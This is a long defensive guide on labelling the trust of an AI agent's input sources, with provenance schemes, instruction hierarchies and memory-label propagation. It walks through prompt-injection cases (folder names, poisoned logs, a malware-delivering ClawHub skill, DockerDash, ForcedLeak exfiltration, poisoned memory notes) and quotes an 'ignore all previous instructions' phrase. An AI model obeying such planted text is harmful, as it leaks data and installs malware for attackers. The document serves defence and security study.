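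Configuration is easy to leave off the list because people think of it as the operator's own. For the same reason, OpenClaw's sandbox code passed configuration settings to Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, without checking them. A malicious plugin, or an agent session that could write to the configuration, could have added a setting that let the confined agent control Docker and so escape the sandbox.

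Error messages pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If an issue's author gets the agent to open a file that doesn't exist, the error message may repeat the file name, which puts the author's words back into the prompt inside text that the program generated.

### Text that nobody regarded as input

Suwansathit and colleagues describe four paths by which text that OpenClaw's developers had considered harmless entered the agent's context: Slack channel metadata, headers in logs, names of linked resources, and file paths. Such text would be harmless in most programs, since a word processor, for example, doesn't treat a folder's name as an instruction.

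OpenClaw put the path of its current folder into the system prompt. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27001 Detail* (2026), a folder name with line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break the structure of the prompt and add instructions to it. Since version 2026.2.15, the program has removed those characters but not ordinary words, so a folder name containing a command in plain English would presumably still reach the model. The path therefore still needs a row in the inventory.

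Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a similar flaw, in which the program inserted a linked resource's title and address into the prompt without validating them properly.

Logs are harder to spot as an input source because the text may sit in a file for days before a model reads it. In Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), researchers setting up OpenClaw asked the agent to find their configuration mistakes, and it read its own logs to do so. The researchers noticed that the logs contained text from outside programs that had tried to connect. Anyone who could reach OpenClaw's gateway could add almost 14,800 characters this way without logging in. When the researchers planted instructions in the logs and asked the agent to debug again, it read the planted text, warned them of a possible prompt injection and didn't obey. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm*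 (2026) treats the flaw as a risk only where a model later reads the logs.

A path into the context doesn't guarantee a successful attack, but an attack through a similar path did succeed elsewhere. Help Net Security describes DockerDash, in which an attacker hid instructions in the metadata of a Docker image (a packaged program). When Docker's assistant, Gordon, inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

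Developers probably miss such paths because they wrote the text around the inserted value. A line like "Current folder:" followed by a variable looks like the developer's text, although somebody else may have chosen the variable's value. A reviewer can search the prompt builder for every variable inserted into fixed text.

### The finance skill

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that prepares an agent for a particular kind of task. OpenClaw loads a skill's instruction file into the context at the start of a session and treats it like instructions the operator wrote. OpenClaw's designers assumed the operator had installed the skill and agreed with its contents.

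Someone exploited this by publishing a fake finance skill on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The instruction file described a stock data tool that needed a helper program, and explained how to download and run that program on Windows and macOS. The skill had no financial functions and was designed to make the agent pass on these instructions, so that a user who trusted the agent would install malware by hand. The attacker kept the malware on other sites, where a scan of the skill's files would not find it. Because the user ran the program, OpenClaw's command policy could not block it.

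An inventory that listed the operator as this skill's writer would repeat OpenClaw's mistake, because the publisher wrote the skill and the operator only chose to install it. OpenClaw also had no signature check for skills, though a signature would only have confirmed that the file came from its malicious publisher.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common malicious skills are. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills it covered, but some of those issues may be careless mistakes. Manual review confirmed that at least eight malicious skills were still available on ClawHub at publication.

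More recent figures come from Ox Security, a vendor that analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning (malicious text in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, while 16% ran code during installation or import. For skills, the corresponding figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. The skill percentages also appear to be shares of flagged components rather than of all skills. The article doesn't give the number of flagged components, so readers can't calculate an overall rate from it.

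The figures are more useful for deciding what a review should look for. A scanner that searched only for code that runs on installation would have missed all the flagged skills. Ox could identify an owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large public registry of JavaScript code. For the remaining servers, the correct entry under "who can write to it" is "unknown".

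### When to split a source

A source needs only one row if the same people can write to all of it. An issue needs at least two, since the website assigns the number and a stranger writes the body. The number is also easier to check, because a program can confirm that it contains only digits. A database often needs at least two rows as well, because developers write its schema (the names and types of its tables and columns), while customers may have typed the contents of some fields.

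The ForcedLeak attack depended on such a field. According to Help Net Security, the malicious instructions came in through a public web form and ended up in a customer record at Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relations. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out through an image address. An inventory with one row for "customer database" would probably have listed only the company's staff as writers.

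Each extra row needs a decision and someone to maintain it, so fields with the same writers and uses, such as an issue's title and body, can share a row. Splitting fields into separate rows helps only if the program keeps them separate. If a tool returns the whole issue as one block of text, the issue number has to share a row with the body until someone changes the tool.

The person who delivers a text may not be its author. Some of the OpenClaw advisories concern Slack events that came through an authenticated connection but carried injected text to the agent. As with Dana's signed email, authentication establishes only who sent the message, and the sender may have pasted in a paragraph by someone else. An authenticated user can also ask for something that the operator's instructions forbid, so Siu and colleagues check the authority of the source separately from whether the agent is pursuing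 an authorised objective. The inventory therefore needs one column for who can write to each source and another for the evidence of who wrote a given text.

### The inventory for the issue-sorting agent

| Input source | Who can write to it | Evidence of who did |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Maintainers | Write access to the settings |
| Chat messages, new and saved | The sender, the author of any pasted text, and the model for its own replies | The sender's account number; none for pasted text |
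| Tool descriptions | Maintainers | The code's change history |
| Issue number and author's account number | The issue website | The secure connection to the website |
| Issue title, body and author's display name | Anyone with an account | The author's account number |
| Comments on an issue | Anyone with an account | The commenter's account number |
| Project files and their names | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accepted, and the agent | The project's change history |
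| Private security reports | Anyone who reports a security hole | Whatever the reporter supplied |
| Memory | The model, after reading any of the above | None |
| Configuration | Maintainers, and the agent if its file tool can reach the settings | File permissions |
| Error text | The developers of the tools, and the author of any name or title it repeats | None |

Strangers wrote the private security reports, so the reports deserve little trust as instructions. They are easy to misjudge because they are in the maintainers' own folder and need strict confidentiality, as only maintainers may see them.

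This agent has no skills, no separate document collection and no connection to other agents. The maintainers should write that down too, so that a later reviewer knows they considered those sources. If they add a tool, they will need new rows for its description and its results, and they should check what text its error messages repeat.

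## Choosing the form of the classification

The inventory for the issue-sorting agent records who can write to each source. Before the maintainers can turn each row into a label that a program can check, they have to decide what kind of label to use. Published schemes take five main forms, and the choice limits every rule the maintainers write afterwards, because a rule that is easy to write in one form may be impossible to write in another.

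### Two levels

The simplest scheme sorts every input into one of two classes. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, define it as a function

prov: I → {command, data}

where I is the set of inputs. Trusted code outside the model computes the function, which has to meet three conditions. The class of an input depends on the authenticated channel it came through, never on its wording. The program can check the class before it acts. And nothing in the class "data" can set off an operation reserved for commands. The first condition rules out a program that treats text as a command because it looks like one, since anybody can imitate the look.

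"Command" and "data" are clearer names than "trusted" and "untrusted" because they cover only one of the four questions about Dana's email: whether the agent may follow instructions in the content. The project's own manual can be classified as data even if everything in it is true.

Two levels, command and data, are enough for the issue-sorting agent to enforce the rule that only a command may cause it to write a file. A stranger's issue is data, so it can't cause the agent to write one. Two levels are not enough if the maintainers want a regular contributor to be able to ask in the chat for a comment on an issue, but not for a change to a file. Treating his messages as commands would let him change the build script, while treating them as data would prevent him from requesting even a comment.

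### An ordered scale

Adding levels solves the contributor's case. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, puts five in a strict order:

tool description < untrusted tool < trusted tool < user input < system instructions

A page copied from the open web is output from an untrusted tool, while a digitally signed reply from a known service could count as output from a trusted one. Data derived from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted source.

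Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, uses four levels, called rings: the operator's instruction, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from tools and the web. The channel determines the ring, and the program allows an action a only if

ring(d) ≥ threshold(a)

for every input d that controls the action. The maintainers could give the contributor's messages a level between a stranger's and a maintainer's. They would set the threshold for requested comments at that level and the threshold for writing files above it.

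A trust scale can also govern which claims the agent accepts. In Shkolnikov's design, a less trusted source may add to an answer but may not overrule a more trusted source. In one example, the task is to summarise information about the Sydney Opera House. A web page mentions guided tours, which the retrieved document doesn't, but it also contains a command to ignore all previous instructions. The system drops the command, keeps the fact about tours and attributes it to "a web source". To do this, it has the model rewrite each less trusted text as plain statements, then gives the model the rewritten texts along with their order of trust. In tests with one model, Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the attacks adapted to the defence. Ordinary code enforces the limits on actions, so those limits don't depend on how often the model resists attacks.

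Some schemes add a second field to a short trust scale. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) wraps each segment of a prompt in a "fence", a triple (C, M, σ) of content, metadata and a digital signature over both. The metadata include a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted) and a type (instructions, content or data). A developer could mark the project's manual as trusted content, so that the model may use its information but should not follow instructions in it.

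In Peh's experiments, fences reduced successful injections from 260 out of 300 to none. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had no training with fences and relied on prompt instructions to follow them, and the tests covered only two kinds of attack. A program can use the signature to reject forged fences, but the signature doesn't ensure that the model acts on genuine ones.

Like the low-water mark, a scale of trust can't keep the security reports private. Strangers wrote the reports, so they have the same trust level as any other message from a stranger, and a threshold low enough to let the agent answer strangers also lets it post a report in public.

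Putting secrecy on the same scale does not help either. Bhattarai and Vu do this in an example order that runs from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential". A private report is both untrusted and confidential, so it needs two labels, as Dana's email does.

### Integrity and confidentiality as separate axes

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give each piece of data a pair of labels (i, R). The integrity label i is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label R can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but in their experiments it is the set of people who may read the data. Two rules use these labels:

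- **Trusted action:** the program permits a call if i = T both for the context in which the model decided on the call and for every argument that needs to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the program permits a call that sends data to a set of recipients Q if Q ⊆ R, so that every recipient may read the data.

A tool with consequences, such as writing a file, has to satisfy the trusted-action rule, while a tool that sends data out can satisfy either that rule or the second one. A stranger's issue has the label (U, everyone), so the agent can post a public comment in response but can't write a file. Once the agent has also read a private report, only the maintainers may read what it produces, so the program blocks the public comment. The trusted-action rule still lets a maintainer publish private text on purpose, provided that nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

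With n users there are 2ⁿ possible sets of readers, but most projects would need only a few. Kolluri and colleagues consider the two rules enough for most practical scenarios, including two standard benchmarks. Microsoft's Agent Framework also uses both axes.

This form still puts all strangers in one class. The maintainers may want to let only themselves and the person who opened an issue ask for a further comment on it. But that person and every other stranger have the same integrity label, U, so any rule based only on these labels must treat them the same way.

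### Labels that name the parties

Some schemes record names instead of a rank. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use labels that record who may observe a piece of data and which sources influenced it. In simplified form, the program permits an action a on data d only if

influence(d) ⊆ allowed(a)

where influence(d) is the set of parties whose text contributed to d. For the further comment, the allowed set is the maintainers and the issue's author. In the researchers' own example, a program fetches a page from phony.com and tries to write its content to a place reserved for data from the user. The fetch adds phony.com to the label, and the write fails.

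Names also allow rules about a single source. The same researchers describe an agent that compiles bibliographies, in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches from DBLP can create the data type for these entries, and the function that writes the bibliography accepts no other type. A general "trusted" level would be too loose here because it would also cover the operator's instructions, and an entry made up in those instructions would still be false.

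Zhou and colleagues tested a policy that lowers the agent's privileges to those of whatever source it has read, which is nearly the rule David C recommends. They simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's whole task with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection. Without the policy, 16% to 42% of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and with it none did. The policy also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. Much of that drop comes from the policy's strictness, so a looser rule using the same labels would probably block less useful work but also stop fewer attacks.

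A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security, the paper with the permission graph, adds time. Siu and colleagues divide the sources at each step t into those that are authenticated now and those that are not:

S = S_auth,t ∪ S_unauth,t

A user leaves S_auth,t when she logs out, and web pages and outside files are never in it. An instruction breaks the basic rule if any of its sources is missing from S_auth,t. A permanent label such as "maintainer" can't reflect the change at logout, because it would still be on her message afterward.

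People often want an agent to follow instructions from an unauthenticated source, for example when they ask it to cook from a recipe on a website. The paper is inconsistent about this case. Its discussion of source authorisation counts it as a violation if a recipe page says "use payment method ending in 9876", even though paying for ingredients serves the task. But its final formula allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. The agent can then follow "bake at 350°F", as intended, but the page can also choose the credit card.

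Labels on origins can't distinguish the two instructions, because both come from the same page and have the same label. The same problem arises if a maintainer tells the issue-sorting agent to follow the steps in a stranger's bug report, and one step is to open a file while the next is to overwrite the build script. One remedy is to label each argument of a call separately, as in the trusted-action rule of Kolluri and colleagues. The page could then influence which ingredients the agent orders, but the user would have to choose the card.

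Applying Siu and colleagues' rule exactly requires a function that identifies which inputs the model actually followed. They present this function as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. To be safe, a program therefore has to count everything the model has read as an influence, and after a long session the set of names may include nearly everyone.

### An order of authority that the model learns

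All the forms so far rely on code outside the model. Model developers also train the model itself to rank instructions, which people call an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, is the best-known example. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one when two conflict. For instructions m₁ and m₂ that conflict:

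if authority(m₁) > authority(m₂), follow m₁

The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers can't override root and system rules, such as the one against helping make a bomb. They can override guidelines, which are defaults, so a user who asks for a mocking speech about himself should normally get one despite a default against abuse.

OpenAI's Model Spec places web pages and tool results at the bottom of its order of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the treatment of untrusted data as "ignored by default". In the first version, from 2024, the model was to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI last updated the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes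 on teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own limits, but none to the order of authority.

A learned order can handle rules about meaning that code can't easily check. Suppose the developer's instructions forbid the agent to promise a release date, and a user presses for one. A simple program can't tell whether a comment amounts to a promise, but a model that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's can decline to make one. But the order doesn't distinguish between people at the same level. A maintainer and a contributor who write in the same chat both have the authority of a user, unless the developer's instructions describe the difference and the model applies it correctly.

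*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, based on 596 short conversations. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%. These figures cover the whole document, including honesty and tone, so they don't separately measure how reliably models follow the order of authority. The test also leaves out agents and deliberate attacks, which matter most to a security policy. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, which may have favoured it, although people wrote or checked the criteria.

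In a more direct, independent test of conflicts, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models pairs of contradictory constraints, one in the system message and one in the user's message. A control put both constraints in the user's message to show which one each model prefers regardless of channel. Three models followed the system message more often than the control predicted, with Gemma-4-31B showing the largest effect. Two showed no effect. The other three, two Llama models and a Qwen model, followed the system message less often than predicted, even though it is supposed to have more authority. When the user's message was written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules), the two Llama models almost never obeyed the system message. Anybody can download the six models that showed an effect, and the results may not carry over to the largest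 commercial models.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) found that models follow rules well when nothing contradicts them, but much less well when something does. Extra training on the hierarchy helped considerably. The problem may arise partly because models respond to the wrong signs of authority. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an experiment in which claims of expertise or social rank influenced models more than formal priority markers did.

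Current commercial models resist familiar attacks. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 standard attacks in a benchmark without any policy in code. But the researchers also cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.

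*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that attackers can get past any boundary a model has learned to draw from text alone. Bhattarai and Vu present this as a theorem, but they only sketch a proof, and they conclude that some text will succeed "with non-zero probability", which could mean one attempt in two or one in a billion.

### The same six sources under each form

This table applies each form to six sources of the issue-sorting agent. It assumes the maintainers publish their standing instructions and tool descriptions with the rest of the code. The memory note comes from a run in which the model had read both the issue and the private report.

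| Source | Two levels | Chinaei's scale | Two axes: integrity; readers | Named parties; authenticated now? | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Command | System instructions | Trusted; everyone | Maintainers; yes | Developer |
| Maintainer's chat message | Command | User input | Trusted; maintainers | Its sender; while logged in | User |
| Tool description | Command | Tool description | Trusted; everyone | Maintainers; yes | Developer |
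| Stranger's issue | Data | Untrusted tool | Untrusted; everyone | Its author; no | None |
| Private security report | Data | Untrusted tool | Untrusted; maintainers | Its reporter; no | None |
| Memory note | Data | The lowest level the model read | Untrusted; maintainers | Everyone whose text the model read; not all | Depends on the role the program gives it |

The issue and the private report have different entries only in the two-axes and named-parties columns. The named-parties entry shows who wrote each one, but the rule that protects the report also depends on a list of readers. Zhou and colleagues keep that list as a separate half of their label.

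The Model Spec column is weak on the memory note. OpenAI (2024) described the user role as input from users, or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A developer who loads saved notes under that role may give a stranger's words a user's authority.

### Whether to trust the user

Chinaei's scale ranks the user just below the system, and Kolluri and colleagues also trust the user. But *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists user instructions as "untrusted by default", along with web content and tool outputs. Peh's basic example also rates user input as untrusted.

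The papers differ in who the attacker is. Chinaei and Kolluri et al. both assume that the attacker plants text in something the agent reads, such as an email, and that the user is the victim. Chinaei explicitly leaves malicious users out of scope. Peh's examples involve an applicant who sends a CV to a job platform and a diner who writes a restaurant review. In these examples, the person who supplies the input may be the attacker, and the company running the program is the victim.

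Zou and colleagues are concerned with verifying identity. In their main scenario, one agent delegates the review of a code change to another, and the second agent can't verify who authorised the task. Their design treats instructions as untrusted by default, which means checking them before they reach the model rather than ignoring them. This may be compatible with Chinaei's scale, since a system could start with every instruction untrusted and raise it to "user input" once it had verified the sender.

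Verification isn't enough if the user herself is hostile. Siu and colleagues describe a logged-in customer who tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing method. An ordered scale can handle this because the operator outranks the customer. It works less well when an employee asks an agent for everybody's salaries and the operator's instructions don't mention salaries. The agent has access to the personnel database but the employee doesn't, so the program has to check the employee's permissions.

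A developer can usually choose a user's trust level by asking whom that user could harm. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer, with their own files, mostly risks their own property, so a high level is reasonable. If many people share an agent that holds data belonging to all of them, each user could attack the others. The issue-sorting agent has both kinds of user. Its maintainers can already change the project's files by other means, so distrusting their requests would gain little. Other people in the chat should get the same trust level as the strangers who file issues, unless the maintainers decide otherwise.

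Even a trusted user may paste in text written by other people. Shkolnikov describes a variant with separate rings for the user's request and for pasted data, so that an instruction in the request may authorise an action that the same instruction in pasted data may not authorise. This requires an interface that keeps the two apart, for instance with a separate box for attachments. If everything arrives in one message box, the program has no basis for telling them apart.

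### Whether to trust the tools

Researchers also disagree about tools. Kolluri and colleagues trust tool implementations, while Chinaei gives tool descriptions the lowest trust level, below a page copied from the open web.

Both positions can hold at once, because a tool's implementation is code that the program runs and its description is text that the model reads. They fit different ways of obtaining tools. If an agent's developers wrote its tools, the code and the descriptions are as reliable as the rest of the program. Chinaei considers external Model Context Protocol servers, which could change their tool descriptions to influence which tool the model picks and what arguments it passes.

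The designs conflict on one point, the use of tool descriptions. The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built learns its security rules from these descriptions, which state whether a tool has consequences or sends data out. The enforcement code doesn't depend on the model reading them correctly, but the agent uses them to plan, and a developer who rated tool descriptions as the least trusted text could hardly use them that way.

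Chinaei's ranking is also hard to defend when the descriptions and results come from a single server. Whoever controls a malicious server can falsify its results as easily as its descriptions, so their origin gives no reason to trust the results more. A better argument for ranking descriptions low is that they enter the prompt before any call and can influence every call, but this concerns how much damage a bad description can do, not how likely it is to be bad. For the issue-sorting agent, the ranking oddly places the maintainers' text below a stranger's bug report.

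Zou and colleagues don't trust the implementation either. They point out that a tool can start another program that does things the tool's declared parameters don't cover, so their design monitors what tools do on the machine. That makes sense for an agent that installs add-ons from a public registry, as OpenClaw does, but is probably excessive for four tools that the maintainers wrote themselves.

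A fixed trust level for "tools" combines separate decisions about a tool's description, results and code. A description can take the level of whoever publishes it, and a result can take the level of whoever wrote the data, even if the tool that fetched it is reliable. The remaining decision is whether to confine the code. Making these decisions separately would let someone who installs an outside server rate its descriptions as untrusted without downgrading descriptions from other publishers.

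### Criteria for choosing

Two trust levels are usually enough for an agent with one user and no data to keep secret. More users call for a finer scheme only if they have different rights. A scale works if those rights are nested, so that of any two parties, one may do everything the other may. Maintainers, contributors and strangers can fit this pattern, but two people who opened different issues don't if each may request a further comment only on their own issue. Maintainers who want such a rule need named labels instead of a scale.

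An agent that can both read data that some people are not allowed to see and send any data out needs a confidentiality label, whatever form its integrity label takes. An agent that reads only public data does not need one.

Labelling work grows faster for some forms than for others. The inventory for the issue-sorting agent has 11 rows, so two levels or a scale require 11 decisions and two axes require 22. Labels with names can require fewer, because a program can copy them from account numbers, but somebody then has to write the allowed set for every action and update it as people join and leave. Extra levels can also add processing at run time. In Shkolnikov's design, if every untrusted channel has its own cleaning step, two levels require two stages and four levels require six.

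Finally, two people who classify the same source should arrive at the same label. They are more likely to agree on a fact, such as who can write to a file, than on whether its content is "partially trusted". The maintainers can test this by classifying the inventory independently and comparing the results. A plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most sources belong in one class, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa,

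κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers classify 20 sources, each calls 14 of them untrusted, and they agree on 18. Then p_o = 0.9, p_e = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and κ is about 0.76. The two sources on which they disagree are more useful than the number. If the reviewers disagree about the facts, someone has to correct the inventory. If they agree on the facts but not on the label, the level needs a clearer definition, or the scheme has more levels than its users can tell apart.

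For the issue-sorting agent, two axes are a reasonable start: two levels of integrity, and two groups of readers (the maintainers and everyone). This handles the private reports, and two reviewers could probably apply it consistently. The program should also store the author's account number with each text, which takes little effort, so that the maintainers can later add rules for contributors or issue authors. The maintainers can also choose a model that follows the order of authority well, since it will attempt fewer forbidden actions, but the decision to write a file should still depend on the labels.

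## Keeping track of trust when data are mixed, summarised or stored

Suppose the maintainers give the issue-sorting agent a fifth tool, which fetches web pages. A maintainer asks in the chat for a summary of a page. The program puts her request and the page's text into the operator's template, and the model writes the summary. The summary didn't exist when the maintainers classified their sources, so it has no row in the inventory, and a propagation rule gives it a trust label instead.

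### The rule and its arithmetic

The usual rule gives derived data the lowest integrity among its inputs, as on Chinaei's scale, and the strictest confidentiality. If the inputs d₁ to dₙ have integrity levels i(d) and sets of permitted readers R(d), the output z gets

i(z) = min(i(d₁), …, i(dₙ))

R(z) = R(d₁) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

*APPA* (2026), a design for tracking labels in agents, combines data in this way. In Kolluri and colleagues' example of the second line, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both.

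Here is the rule applied to the summary, with Chinaei's five levels numbered from 1 (tool descriptions) to 5 (system instructions):

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's template | 5 | Everyone |
| Maintainer's request | 4 | Maintainers |
| Web page | 2 | Everyone |
| Summary | min(5, 4, 2) = 2 | Maintainers |

Averaging the trust levels would give the summary a level of 11/3, or about 3.7, which is higher than that of a trusted tool's output. It would also raise the trust level of the attacker's text whenever the program added another trusted paragraph around it. If the program takes the minimum instead, extra inputs can lower the result but never raise it. The order of mixing also doesn't matter, so a summary of a summary needs no special rule.

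The table assumes that the model had no tool descriptions in its prompt. Those would pull the summary down to 1.

The rule needs an addition for tools, because a tool called with trusted arguments can still return untrusted text. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) therefore gives each tool its own output label and combines it with the labels of the arguments.

### Why a summary stays untrusted

The summary should not get a higher trust label than the page, even though the model wrote it in its own words. If the page gives a false download address for the compiler, a faithful summary repeats the address. And if the page contains an injected instruction that works, the attacker has some control over what the summary says. In Girrens and Wang's design, a model that processes untrusted text can never raise the text's integrity, since an attacker could otherwise use a summary to "launder" his content.

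In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler says an LLM should be trusted exactly as much as its least trusted input. He applies the same rule to preprocessing, so converting a page to a structured data format doesn't raise its trust level.

### Choices that depend on untrusted data

Untrusted data can also affect an action without supplying any of its content. Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to write "compiler unavailable" into a status file if the web page reports an outage. She supplies the file name and the text, but whoever edits the page decides whether the agent writes it.

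SPA handles this case by labelling the point the program has reached. For each request, a model first writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. Before any tool runs, ordinary code goes through the plan and keeps a label called the program-counter label, or pc, which starts as the label of the user's request. At a condition, the code combines the pc with the labels of whatever the condition examines. Each step inside the branch then gets a label that combines the pc with the labels of the step's own inputs.

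On the five-level scale, the pc starts at 4 and drops to min(4, 2) = 2 inside the branch. The step that writes the file has arguments at level 4, but its effective level is min(2, 4) = 2. If writing a file requires level 4, the checker rejects the plan, whereas one that checked only the arguments would accept it.

Both branches of a condition get the same pc, because the checker can't determine in advance which one will run. Similarly, if a loop in the plan posts one comment for each item listed on a page, the page's author decides how many comments the agent posts, so each comment takes the page's label. The restriction ends with the branch or loop, and later steps can't use values created inside it.

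In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads its context and either proposes a call or doesn't, with no written branches to inspect. Every call therefore depends, in effect, on everything in the context, so the trusted-action rule of Kolluri and colleagues checks the label of the context as well as the labels of the arguments.

Girrens and Wang's tests provide only modest evidence that the labels themselves help. In AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of tool-using agents, writing the plan before reading any outside text had already reduced successful attacks to four in 949 runs, and adding the labels stopped those four.

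### How a web page becomes a trusted note

Text in memory is harder to label than text within a single run, because the program usually keeps the text but discards the run's history. Suppose that on Monday, an attacker's page about the compiler gives a false download address, and the model saves a note that the compiler has moved there. On Tuesday, the program loads the note under the heading "Notes from earlier sessions". A maintainer asks the agent to repair the build script, and the model writes the attacker's address into it. The agent read nothing from the web on Tuesday, so a program that labels only new inputs treats the whole context as trusted.

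Neither the page nor the note has to contain an instruction. Girrens and Wang describe a similar case. On Monday an agent saves an invoice containing the attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

Girrens and Wang's remedy is to store each result as a value, a label, and a description of what the value represents. When a later request arrives, the planning model sees only the description. If its plan uses the stored value, the program retrieves it together with its original label. With labels on, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where they needed one and it existed, so hiding the values didn't prevent reuse. It is less clear how well the design stops delayed attacks, because Girrens and Wang concede that their attack barely tests this.

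In any such design, the program has to write the label, because the words "According to a maintainer" at the start of a note may have come from the page.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose a memory that records where each entry came from. Their system, MemLineage, gives each entry a number, and a higher number means less trust:

| Class | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
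| 0 | Trusted | A note the user asked the agent to save |
| 1 | Derived-trusted | A summary of such notes |
| 2 | Derived-untrusted | A summary that draws on a web page |
| 3 | External | The web page |

Each entry also records its writer, the time it was written, and its parents, which are the entries the model had in its context at that time. Each parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced c. A digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody can change a label without the writer's key.

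A new entry gets the worst class among its strong parents, meaning those whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

MemLineage refuses a sensitive action, such as sending an email, if the memory that justifies it is in class 2 or 3. (Taken literally, the formula puts a summary of a web page in class 3, although the paper's prose usually calls it derived-untrusted. Either class blocks the action.)

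There are several ways to set the weights. The simplest is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1, which reproduces the ordinary propagation rule for any τ below 1. Another is to have a second model score each parent's influence.

A higher threshold τ protects less, because more parents fall below it and lose their effect. Ouyang and Hou calculate this for a judge whose scores decline with each step away from the web page, so that step k has weight 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. The first five weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. The page's label therefore disappears at the fifth round of summarising with τ = 0.3, and at the third with τ = 0.5. These scores come from a script, and no one has shown that real judges' scores decline at this rate.

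If no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry becomes class 0, fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but they admit that it is the most permissive choice for the check on actions. An attacker can therefore make his text trusted by getting the judge to score every parent low.

### What the MemLineage experiments found

The main test used scripted attacks and a scripted agent, so each result is a yes or no, not a rate. With no defence, all three attacks on memory worked. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer. MemLineage stopped all three, including one in which the agent itself wrote the harmful entry after summarising a planted text. Every parent in this test had a weight of 1, so the result supports the plain propagation rule but provides little evidence about the scoring.

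Another test repeated the Monday-and-Tuesday pattern. In the first session the agent summarised an outside document and saved the summary, and in the second it recalled only the summary and tried to send an email:

| Defence | Label on the summary | Recorded parents | Did the email go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | 0 | Yes |
| Signatures only | Trusted | 0 | Yes |
| MemLineage | External | 1 | No |

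The signature in the second row was genuine and proved who had written the summary, but the record no longer included the document it summarised.

The effect was smaller with real models, because they often did not act on the planted text. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The counts for GPT-5.4-mini were 2 of 10 and none of 10, and GPT-5.2 never attempted to send it. With samples this small, chance could explain much of the difference. Ouyang and Hou also tested an agent they had deliberately made gullible on six banking tasks, and successful attacks fell from six to none.

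They also looked for ways around their own system and found three. The agent could save an entry without recording its parent, a page's weight could fall below the threshold among stronger trusted parents (0.2 against τ = 0.3), or the text could go through five rounds of summarising. Stricter settings closed all three gaps. The setting that closes the first gap blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. It also blocks a reminder the user saved herself, unless she confirms it again.

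### When everything carries the lowest label

The main objection to propagation is that it spreads labels too widely, because the program has to treat everything the model has read as a possible influence on its output. Every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and other researchers call it label creep.

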